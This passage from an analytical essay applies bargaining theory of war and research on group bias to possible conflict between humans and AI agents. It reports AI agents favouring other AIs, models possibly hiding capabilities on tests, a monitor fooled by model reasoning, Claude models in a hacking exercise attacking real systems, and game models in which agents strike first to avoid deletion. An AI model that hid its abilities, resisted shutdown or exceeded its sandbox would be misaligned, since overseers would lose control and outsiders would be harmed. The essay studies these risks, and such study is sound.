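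Players gave less to AIs than to humans, and the gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent (£0.16 a round) or as acting for a person (£0.15), although the data do not rule out a modest difference. Giving less to a machine need not be hostile, because a program has no use for money, but if that were the whole explanation, the gap should have shrunk when the AI was acting for a person. Bias against AI could therefore cost people money if they send an agent to negotiate for them. Godazgar and colleagues could not tell whether players cared less about an AI's interests or just expected it to bargain differently. The gap was nearly twice as large when "humans" were the majority in the group as when "AIs" were.

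*A moral Turing test*, a 2026 paper on how people judge moral arguments by humans and language models, suggests that the labels "human" and "AI" may be enough to trigger favouritism, as group labels did in Tajfel's experiments. It also suggests that people may see AI as an outgroup because they do not regard it as a moral agent. People might be less likely to see uploads this way, since uploads could describe guilt and loyalty they remember feeling.

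### How AI agents treat humans

Language models learn to favour one group over another from text written by people who do so. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the base models, which have had no further training to make them helpful or polite, favoured "us" and disparaged "them". So did completions from some of the models with that training.

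Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated Tajfel's experiment with 64 AI agents playing the role of schoolchildren. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 treated both recipients about equally, and lower columns favoured the agent's own group. The experiment used three tables, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained.

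| Loss to the other group per point gained | Column 7 | Average choice, other group made up of agents | Average choice, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | (0, 0) | 4.67, close to (4, −5) | 6.73 |
| One point | (12, 12) | 4.17, close to (15, 9) | 6.72 |
| About half a point | (−2, −2) | 2.84, close to (11, −10) | 6.95 |

The agents clearly favoured their own group over other agents. The bias vanished when they learned that the other group was human, and returned when they came to doubt this. In the most extreme condition, the average choice on the third table fell to 2.22, lower than against other agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a norm of treating humans fairly, but applied it only when it believed it was dealing with a human. Agents on the internet often have no reliable way to tell whether they are dealing with a human.

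The experiment shares some weaknesses with Tajfel's. The instructions told agents that their own outcome depended on what others gave them, so they too had a reason to favour groupmates who might reciprocate. The bias was largest on the third table, where favouring one's own group also raised the total number of points. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models and found that much of this bias depends on agents giving up nothing by being generous. When agents divided ten points between two others and could keep none, as in most such experiments, an arbitrary group label had a large effect on how most models divided them. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 in the models that had shown it strongly.

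The agents' choices depended more on what they had seen their group do. After a history in which everyone shared equally, every model treated the two groups almost the same. After one in which an agent's own group had favoured the other group, every model favoured the other group too. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided points evenly when they played with copies of themselves. But when Chen gave them a made-up history in which each group favoured its own members, Astra and Sonnet gave their own group between 5 and 6 points more than the other, while Opus gave its own less than 1 point more. None of Chen's groups was human, so it is unclear whether a norm of treating people fairly would hold after a similar history.

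Group identity can also affect whom an agent believes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions along with seven identical wrong answers from other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group label, 17.4% when they were AI assistants like themselves, and 11.8% when they were human. Only the increase for AI was statistically significant, so the models trusted other AIs more without clearly discounting humans. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, one correct answer from outside the group made them more likely to follow their own group's mistake, though this effect was weakest when the outsider was human. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the group effects, so people may find it easier to correct a team of agents that reason before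 answering.

Bias against humans can arise without any mention of groups. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a human and the other by an AI. When GPT-4 wrote the AI descriptions, models chose the AI-described product 89% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The difference was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). There were only 13 human judges, and the models are now old.

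Critics suggested that the models might simply be responding to effective writing. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that the models generally chose the AI-written descriptions more often than the human judges did. They accept that the models may be reacting to a familiar style rather than to the writer's identity, but point out that human sellers lose business either way. Work by Jiannan Xu, described in TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, supports the style explanation. It suggests that models screening job applications may prefer résumés written by the same model not only to those written by humans but also to those written by other models, which loyalty to AI as a class would not explain.

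### From points to political hostility

Dividing points unfairly is far from wanting to disenfranchise or attack a group. To go that far, participants must dislike the outgroup, not merely expect favours from their own side. They must also be willing to harm it, even at a loss to themselves, and many others must be willing to join in. Karp's experiment casts doubt on whether participants dislike the outgroup, and Mummendey's on whether they are willing to harm it. Chen's shows how far a bias can shrink when acting on it requires a sacrifice. Wang's agents did take points away from the outgroup, but the points could not buy anything and losing them hurt nobody.

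None of these experiments tests how groups organise for conflict. At Robbers Cave, adults provided the rival teams, the prizes and the opportunity for conflict. Political movements need leaders, money and a grievance that people will make sacrifices for. Most neighbouring ethnic groups never go to war with each other, even though their identities are much stronger than those based on a shared preference for Klee's paintings.

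AI agents could organise more easily than humans, because they communicate quickly and many are copies of one model. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face justified sacrificing individual agents for what they called the collective. This may reflect commitment to a shared task more than hostility to humans.

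The experiments are better evidence of a risk of exclusion, which does not require hostility. A human seller whose advertisement an AI chooses 11% of the time, as in the GPT-4 product test, could go out of business even if no agent wishes her harm. If shops and employers all used a few similar models, she would meet the same preference everywhere, whereas the prejudices of many separate human buyers might partly cancel out. People who lost thousands of such decisions would then have the kind of material grievance that realistic conflict theory describes.

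How much of this evidence applies depends on the agent. Enhanced and unaugmented people are all human, so Sherif's and Tajfel's findings apply to both sides of a dispute between them. They should also apply to unedited uploads, which would think like the people they were copied from. Results for AI agents vary so much with the model, the instructions and what the agent has recently seen that no single experiment reveals a stable attitude to humans. Developers can at least test for group biases and train against them.

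### Shared tasks and personal ties

Besides shared tasks like Sherif's, psychologists recommend personal contact between groups. Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice best when the groups have equal status, share goals, cooperate, and have the authorities' support. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies in 2006 and found that people with more contact were generally less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21.

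Enhanced and unaugmented humans could meet Allport's conditions for reducing prejudice through contact in any school or workplace that admitted both. Early uploads might too, because they could return to colleagues they remember. Speed would be an obstacle, since an upload running a thousand times faster than a human would have to slow down to share a task. Laws that treat uploads as property would remove two of the conditions, equal status and official support.

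Many people already share tasks with AI agents, but usually as user and tool. *Beyond Overlap*, a 2026 study of people's relationships with AI, found that those who identified with AI felt less threatened by it only if they also regarded it as part of themselves. Among people who saw AI as most separate from themselves, those who identified with it more felt slightly more threatened. These findings are correlational, so feeling less threatened may lead people to regard AI as part of themselves, rather than the reverse. Repeated dealings alone may not reduce hostility either. In Godazgar's experiment, the same three players bargained for ten rounds, and the gap between "humans" and "AIs" did not clearly narrow, though the players were competing for shares. Godazgar and colleagues cite other work in which differences in treatment shrank when AI agents behaved fairly, and a 2025 study by Jiang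 and colleagues in which people learned to prefer trustworthy AI partners to human ones.

Goodwill towards one member of a group may not extend to the rest. In a study published in 2020, the political scientist Salma Mousa added Muslim players to some Christian amateur football teams in Iraq after the war against Islamic State. Their Christian teammates became friendlier to Muslims within the league, but were not clearly more willing to mix with Muslims elsewhere. Chen's agents behaved similarly. The stronger models rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, but one member's generosity barely changed how they treated the rest of that member's group. A person who loves one AI companion might still vote against rights for AI systems in general.

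Ties with AI agents also depend on memory. An agent that starts every task with no record of earlier ones cannot become attached to the people it has worked with, and a company can replace it with a new model overnight. Developers could instead train agents to value cooperation with humans from the start, without years of acquaintance. This approach would depend on alignment, and people would have to trust the developer's claim that the training had worked.

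The two groups of boys in Sherif's Robbers Cave experiment made peace partly because neither could move a truck alone. Humans and AI agents can share tasks today because each can still do things the other cannot, but agents would have less need for human partners in tasks they could finish by themselves. The boys also had little to fear from each other once their tournament was over, whereas people who had grown fond of a badly misaligned agent might ignore a real threat.

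## Why opposed parties fight instead of bargaining

Fighting harms both sides, so some peaceful deal should suit them better, as in the earlier example of the power station. Hostility alone therefore does not explain why groups go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

Suppose A and B dispute a pot worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. This *bargaining range* is 20 wide, the same as the combined cost of the war. If the two sides dislike risk, the range is wider, because a settlement avoids the gamble of war.

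The fact that both sides wanted the same land, or that nobody could stop them from attacking, therefore doesn't explain why they didn't divide it. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but Fearon points out that the parties can add money to the deal or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the example, a draw that gave A a 60% chance of the whole pot would be worth 10 more than war to each side. But the loser of the draw might still fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes that when an indivisible prize leads to war, the underlying problem is that the sides cannot bind themselves to a settlement.

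### Disagreement about who would win

Bargaining can fail if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and if they fight, the winner takes all of it but each side loses 10 in the fighting. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A will accept no less than 70 and B no less than 50, which together exceed the 100 available.

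Two sides that disagree about who would win a war could avoid fighting by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires one side to know something the other doesn't. But each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, which makes its claims hard to believe. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it announced that its forces were better than Russia assumed. Explaining its battle plan might have been more convincing, but would have made the plan less likely to work.

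Whoever makes an offer under these conditions has to guess what the other side will accept. Suppose humans are bargaining with a group of AI agents and think it equally likely that the group's chance of winning a war is 30% or 70%. The pot and the costs are the same as before. An offer of 60 would satisfy even a strong group and leave humans with 40. An offer of 20 would satisfy only a weak group. It would leave humans with 80 if the group was weak and a war worth 20 to them if it was strong, for an average of 50. Humans therefore do better on average with the low offer, even though it carries a 50% risk of war. A warning from a strong group would not be credible, because a weak group would give the same one.

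Powell thinks private information is a better explanation of why some wars start than of how long they last. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Learning more about an opponent can also make war more likely. As Britain became surer during 1939 of what Hitler wanted, it also became surer that it would rather fight than give it to him.

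### Promises that a stronger side would break

A *commitment problem* can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose humans and AI agents have a pot of 100 to divide now and another 100 later. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance later. A war costs each side 10, and the winner of a war now gets both pots.

| | Humans get | AI agents get |
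|---|---|---|
| War now | 80% of 200, minus 10 = 150 | 20% of 200, minus 10 = 30 |
| Peace without a binding promise | At most 100 + 30 = 130 | At least 70 |
| A binding split | 155 | 45 |

Without a binding promise, the agents can offer humans at most the whole first pot now. Later, the agents would expect 70 from a war, so they would concede at most 30 of the second pot. Humans therefore do better by attacking now. Both sides would prefer the binding split to war, but the agents cannot guarantee that they will honour it once they are stronger.

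Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects to be attacked. In the example, humans would have a reason to strike even if the agents would never start a war. German leaders in 1914 had a similar worry about Russia, whose growing strength would have let it press harder in the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war.

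The agents would keep to the binding split only if they lost something by breaking it. Suppose humans received the whole first pot and 55 of the second. The agents could later demand up to 90 of the second pot instead of their promised 45, so the penalty would have to exceed 45.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a similar problem between states: how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and that intentions can change because leaders are replaced or tempted by new power. Changing intentions would be a worse problem with AI agents, since a developer can replace or retrain the system that made a promise. But retraining could also help to bind an agent, if developers knew how to instil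 a lasting commitment and humans could verify it. Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make a threatening action difficult or impossible, instead of only penalising it, though some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

A large advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first but only a 45% chance if B does. A now needs 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs 45, together more than the pot. Cyberattacks and control over power supplies might create such advantages between humans and AI agents. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to start a war. European leaders believed strongly in attacking first in 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

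Powell points out that peace has running costs too. If A and B each had to spend 12 on permanent defences, peace would waste 24 of the pot, while a war that removed the need for defences would waste only 20. Humans who had to monitor every data centre indefinitely might make a similar calculation.

Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. The bargaining model can therefore identify dangerous situations but does not give the probability of war.

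### Goldstein's case for war between AI and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI agents in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026). He considers agents that have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate an opponent's choices and are about as powerful as humans. Weaker agents would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain. He argues that information failures, power shifts and missing focal points would make war with agents between these extremes unusually likely.

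Information failures are likely because nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test scores into its odds of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI, and one might be fought over computer networks instead of territory. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and nobody fully understands how they reach decisions.

Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone does not cause disagreement. Two equally uncertain sides could settle on the same odds, and if both dislike gambling with their survival, they have an extra reason to make a deal. But he argues that their estimates might differ because AI agents may analyse evidence differently, both sides may bluff, and many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile. If a war over a pot of 100 would cost each side 10, humans who thought they were certain to win would demand at least 90. If the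 agents thought they had a 40% chance, they would demand at least 30, and no deal could satisfy both sides. By Fearon's strict standard, rational parties would not read the same evidence differently, so this part of Goldstein's argument depends on at least one side making mistakes, which are common in human wars.

AI advisers might make escalation more likely. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which AI agents ran eight simulated nations and soon began arms races, even from neutral starting conditions. Current models may behave differently, and the agents acted for states, not for AI systems as a group.

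Power shifts are the strongest part of Goldstein's argument. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors. A fast shift is especially dangerous because it leaves the declining side little time to find allies or negotiate. Goldstein's precedents include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from acquiring a bomb. Humans might be tempted to act early for the same reason. They could disable most of today's agents by shutting down data centres, though at great economic cost.

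Some disputes would be about power itself. Humans might want an off-switch for AI agents, and the agents might want the right to improve themselves. Goldstein thinks compromise on these questions is unusually difficult, because even a limited right to self-improvement would make the agents stronger in the next negotiation. Finland had a similar reason to refuse Stalin a few small islands in 1939, since it feared he would use them to demand more. Fearon argues that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the odds of winning one. Humans and agents might find smaller concessions, such as allowing agents to improve at medicine but not at hacking, or requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. Limiting self-improvement in this way would work only if the abilities could be separated, and programming skill, for example, is useful for both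 medicine and hacking.

Missing focal points would matter mainly once a war had begun. A *focal point* is an obvious solution that each side expects the other to choose without an explicit agreement, such as stopping at a river or not using poison gas. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

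Human armies sometimes spare enemy cities because their own cities are vulnerable. AI agents might have no cities, civilians or prisoners to protect, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein concludes that a conflict could escalate towards total war even if both sides wanted to limit it.

This argument is weaker than the one about power shifts. In Goldstein's game, neither side gains by breaking a limit it expects the other to respect, and Fearon thinks two parties should be able to solve such a problem by talking. A more serious danger would arise if AI agents had nothing to protect, because they would then gain from total war even if humans held back, and agreeing on a limit would not help. But AI agents would probably have things to protect, including data centres, power lines and stored copies of themselves. A rule that protected both hospitals and backup archives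 might give each side a reason to comply.

### Testing Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work, and war games. Better information would help if the danger came from false optimism, but it would not solve a commitment problem. Accurate tests might even make war more likely by showing humans that their advantage was about to disappear. Capable systems might also learn to fail the tests on purpose. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) finds in a related model that if humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, even aligned systems could have a reason to hide their abilities.

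He also proposes limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. This addresses the commitment problem directly. In the example with two pots, if a cap kept the humans' later chance of winning just above 60%, instead of letting it fall to 20%, humans would do better by keeping the peace, even if the agents later drove the hardest possible bargain. The agents could still get nearly 50, compared with 30 from a war. Fearon similarly argues that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength if this prevents an attack.

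The cap would be hard to enforce. Every major developer would have to obey it, although each could profit by breaking it, and inspectors would have to detect progress that companies or AI systems wanted to hide. The danger would also return if governments lifted the cap before anyone had found a way to make promises binding.

Goldstein suggests creating focal points by separating civilian from military AI systems and by publishing "price lists" that state which computing cluster the other side would lose for each human city it destroyed. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed such lists for nuclear war. They would be a weak deterrent if agents could keep backups elsewhere. A civilian label would also be hard to trust, because an operator could quickly give the same AI system a military task.

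A more radical proposal is to give AI systems a state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Its border would be an obvious focal point, and its government could sign treaties and punish agents that broke them. But the state would also let AI systems build up computing power beyond human control, which could cause the power shift that humans feared. This risk would be lowest at first, while the state needed imported chips and fuel that humans could withhold. If it learned to make its own, humans would lose that leverage and face an organised rival.

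Goldstein's alternative is to make AI systems citizens of existing democracies. He relies partly on *democratic peace* theory, which holds that democracies almost never go to war with each other. The evidence comes from states whose voters could die in a war or lose relatives. It is unclear whether voters with backups of themselves would be as cautious. Copying voters would also distort elections under most voting rules.

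Citizenship would solve only part of the commitment problem. A vote would give AI agents some assurance that humans would keep their promises, and so a reason not to rebel. But in the example, humans are losing power and need assurance about the future, and giving the agents votes might speed up that loss. Humans would be safer if the constitution also protected their property and basic rights, and if agents could not easily amend it after becoming the majority. Courts and police would still have to enforce those protections against the stronger side.

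Goldstein also favours more trade between humans and AI agents, because both would then lose more by fighting. He and Peter Salib have modelled the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma that property and contract rights might help to solve. In the bargaining model, larger losses from war widen the range of deals both sides would accept. If each side's loss in the two-pot example rose from 10 to 25, war now would be worth 135 to humans and peace up to 145. Peace might then be possible without a binding promise, but only if the agents later conceded nearly as much as they could.

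### Whether AI agents would form a single party

In the examples so far, AI agents form one side with common interests. Goldstein considers how they might come to do so without already having a government. They could start with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money, make collective decisions by online vote and set up their own police. They might instead end up in control of a weak state after a civil war. He adds that a single powerful system or a swarm of identical agents could also fight a war, and that the structure of the conflict matters more than how the agents are organised.

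Bargaining depends partly on how the parties are organised. Agents that work for rival companies have opposing tasks, and even exact copies may have different goals if each cares about its own survival or its own user. In a war, humans would probably have AI agents on their side too, so the main division might be between two groups of humans, each with agents loyal to it. Any agents that wanted to fight for AI systems in general would first have to persuade the others to join them.

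Agents that are divided can be weaker, but peace with them can also be harder. If ten separate groups of agents sign an agreement and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Powell describes a related problem in which rival factions within a country fight because they cannot commit to a way of sharing resources, although a united country would have kept the peace. Goldstein suggests using varied AI designs so that agents find it difficult to coordinate against humans. Humans could then lack one of the advantages of an AI state, which is a representative able to guarantee a deal.

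Humans are also divided among themselves. A company that earns billions from AI agents might oppose a shutdown that its government wants, and politicians might exaggerate the threat from AI to distract voters from other problems. Fearon considers such divisions very important in real wars, but he sets them aside to find out whether even united, rational parties would fight.

Recent incidents offer little evidence that AI agents are becoming a party with interests of their own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

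In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but because the company had the same name as the fictional target, the model assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it understood that it was attacking real systems, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

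Anthropic attributes this behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, saying that the models kept pursuing their assigned tasks and interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It found only one instance of Claude in each run, no coordination with other agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide what had happened. Anthropic was judging its own products, and has arranged for the evaluator METR to investigate independently. It also revised its first account, which had accepted the models' statements about being in a simulation too readily.

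This kind of danger needs a different response from a conflict of interest. Offering Mythos 5 property or a vote would not have stopped it, because it was trying to complete an exercise, not improve its position. Isolating the test from the internet would have prevented the attack, and better training or monitoring might have. But monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

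The OpenAI agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face are a better example of collective action, because they justified sacrificing individual agents for a "collective". Yet a team can cooperate on one task without wanting anything for AI systems in general. It would be stronger evidence of a separate party if agents from different developers refused their assigned tasks, pooled resources and made the same demands on behalf of AI systems.

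Reckless agents could still start a war between humans. If an agent attacked a hospital or a power grid in another country, that country might believe the agent's owner or government had ordered the attack. The bargaining model would then apply to the two governments, and the agent's behaviour would be one more source of false information about their intentions.

### Uploads and enhanced humans

Uploads would be easier to understand than AI agents, because they would start with human motives and ways of thinking. They would also share many human focal points. For example, an upload would remember why people object to torture or to killing prisoners, and might expect its opponents to remember too. An upload could hand over a copy of itself for questioning, to show how it would respond to an offer. The copy would reveal a lot about the upload's current intentions, but the original could later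 change its mind or have itself edited.

Backups would make uploads harder to deter. Suppose uploads had a 60% chance of winning a war over a pot of 100, and backups cut their losses from fighting from 10 to 2. The least they would accept would rise from 50 to 58, while humans could still concede up to 70. The bargaining range would shrink from 20 to 12, so small errors in either side's estimates would be more likely to rule out a deal.

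Power could also shift quickly. Uploads running at a thousand times human speed could do 25 years of planning in about nine days. They could also copy themselves as fast as hardware allowed, so humans might have to decide whether to trust them before a parliament could meet. Cheap hardware and high speed would therefore make the commitment problem severe even if uploads and humans understood each other well. If uploads were slow and expensive at first, as seems likely, humans would have longer to negotiate and more to offer.

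Enhanced humans fit the bargaining model least well. They would grow up in the same families and under the same courts as everyone else, so judges could enforce many of the agreements that separate states would struggle to keep. Their numbers would take decades to grow, and unaugmented humans could see this happening. Annas and colleagues fear that unaugmented humans would strike first, but they assume that a new species would become dominant and could not credibly promise to respect the old one. Such a commitment problem could arise if enhanced people gained control of the courts and the army, but unaugmented humans would probably have many years before then to strengthen legal protections or widen access to enhancement.

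## Whether legal rights for AIs would prevent conflict

Enhanced and unaugmented humans can often rely on each other's promises because either side can sue. An AI agent cannot sue, own money or sign a binding contract. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the lack of these rights makes war between humans and AI more likely, and that agents should have some of the rights that companies already have. Goldstein also expects shifts in power to make such a war likely, and both arguments cover the same kind of agents, whether or not they are conscious.

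### The prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs

The law treats an AI system as the property of whoever made it. The owner may copy, retrain or delete it, with the backing of the police and courts. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to use this power against misaligned systems. If an agent's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, a replacement with an 80% overlap is worth much more to the owner, who will switch the old one off. The owner gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone shares the risk that the old agent will resist. An agent that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Since governments would side with the owner, the agent also has a reason to strike at humans in general.

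Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either ignores the other or attacks it, meaning that it tries to disable the other side permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack | 1,000 each | Agents 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI agents ignore | Agents 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for the agents whatever humans do. If humans attack, the agents get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the agents get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Humans face the same choice, so the result is a *prisoner's dilemma* in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

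Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner gains the resources the loser would have used, and that attacking is better than having to defend. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If a surprise attack brought only 2,900 instead of 5,000, for example, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

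Threatening to punish agents would not help in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, because an agent that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that would give agents something to lose.

### Why a right not to be deleted is fragile

The obvious legal right to give AIs is a right not to be deleted or retrained without good reason. Salib and Goldstein call this a *negative* right because it protects AIs from certain treatment but gives them no means to pursue their own goals. Their owners could still make them work almost entirely for human purposes.

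| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack | 1,000 each | Agents 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI agents obey | Agents 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

The agents now do better by obeying an exploitative owner (1,500) than by attacking one (1,000). Humans do better by exploiting obedient agents (3,500) than by leaving them alone (3,000). Neither side wants to change its behaviour, so there is no war. But humans are safe only as long as they exploit the agents, because if they left the agents alone, the agents could get 5,000 by attacking.

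The peace also depends on the size of the payoffs. In this model, what the agents gain from rights comes out of the 5,000 that humans would get from a lone attack. The agents need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the agents to ignoring them, so 5,000 is enough for both. If a lone attack yielded only 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would work, because giving the agents even 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999.

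This part of the argument may be too pessimistic. It assumes that humans and obedient agents can share only what humans would gain by destroying the agents. If the agents kept working, they might produce far more than that, which would leave more to share in a deal.

Salib and Goldstein's other objection is that a promise of protection may not be credible. Every protection for the agents requires humans to give something up, so humans gain more by repealing a more generous one. If the agents expect a repeal, they face the same incentives as they would without the protection and have a reason to attack before it happens. The agents' growing power makes this worse because it also gives humans a reason to strike early.

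### Contract, property and tort rights

A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would not solve the problem either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead want agents to be able to make small, ordinary deals. For example, an agent might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

Without a court, even one such deal is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if neither does. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the victim can sue, the cheat has to pay compensation and both end up with 2. Keeping the deal is then the best choice whatever the other side does.

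Contracts would be of little use to agents that could not keep what they earned, so these agents would also need property rights. They would need tort rights too, so that they could claim damages from anyone who wrongfully harmed them. Otherwise, a human could threaten to destroy an agent unless it accepted a bad deal. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it convicted. Foreigners could not recover money they had lent to an imprisoned merchant, and they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

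One deal worth 3 is no match for an attack worth 5,000, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. The large game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack | 1,000 each | Agents 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI agents trade | Agents 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

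Trade also makes the rights more credible, because humans would lose by repealing them. A sale leaves both humans and agents better off, whereas a right not to be deleted only transfers value from humans to agents.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging but not decisive, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

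The count of 1,667 trades assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real agent could trade for years, keep the proceeds and then attack. The article's appendix works through a game of three rounds, in which trade is worth 4 a round and an attack by one side alone is worth 10. Trading in every round brings 12, which is more than the 10 from attacking. But if an attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Past trade therefore does not protect either side from attack. Both sides must expect enough trade in the future, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the game must have no known end.

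They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But more trades would not always be enough. If every trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, all future trade would be worth only 3,000 on average, however many more rounds were possible. For it to be worth more than 5,000, the chance would have to be below 0.06%. Since agents could trade millions of times a day, the risk per trade might be tiny. But an election or a planned replacement model could still make one side expect trade to stop.

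Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that humans would, but accept that this argument would fail if the agents were short of energy, which humans also need.

### How much trust peace would require

War remains possible even when trade is worth more than an attack, because if the agents expect humans to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their final game is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both sides trade and one where both attack, and in each, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

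One argument for giving AIs legal rights is that the much higher payoff from trade makes it the rational choice. This depends on how much higher the payoff is and how likely the other side is to trade. Suppose peaceful trade is worth *V* to each side, and *p* is the chance that the other side will trade instead of attacking. Trading is then worth *pV* on average, while attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better only if *p* is greater than 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

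| Future trades expected | Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

If trade is worth only slightly more than an attack, almost any doubt about the other side would lead to war, so trade has to be worth considerably more to withstand ordinary suspicion.

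Salib and Goldstein want to grant AI agents rights early, before the agents are strong enough to threaten humanity. Humans could take the work of weak agents without paying, so paying for it would be a costly signal that they meant to cooperate. One worry is that the rights would be hard to withdraw if granting them proved to be a mistake. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would probably unite and override the rights if agents did something terrifying. But agents could foresee this too, and rights that are easier to withdraw would reassure them less.

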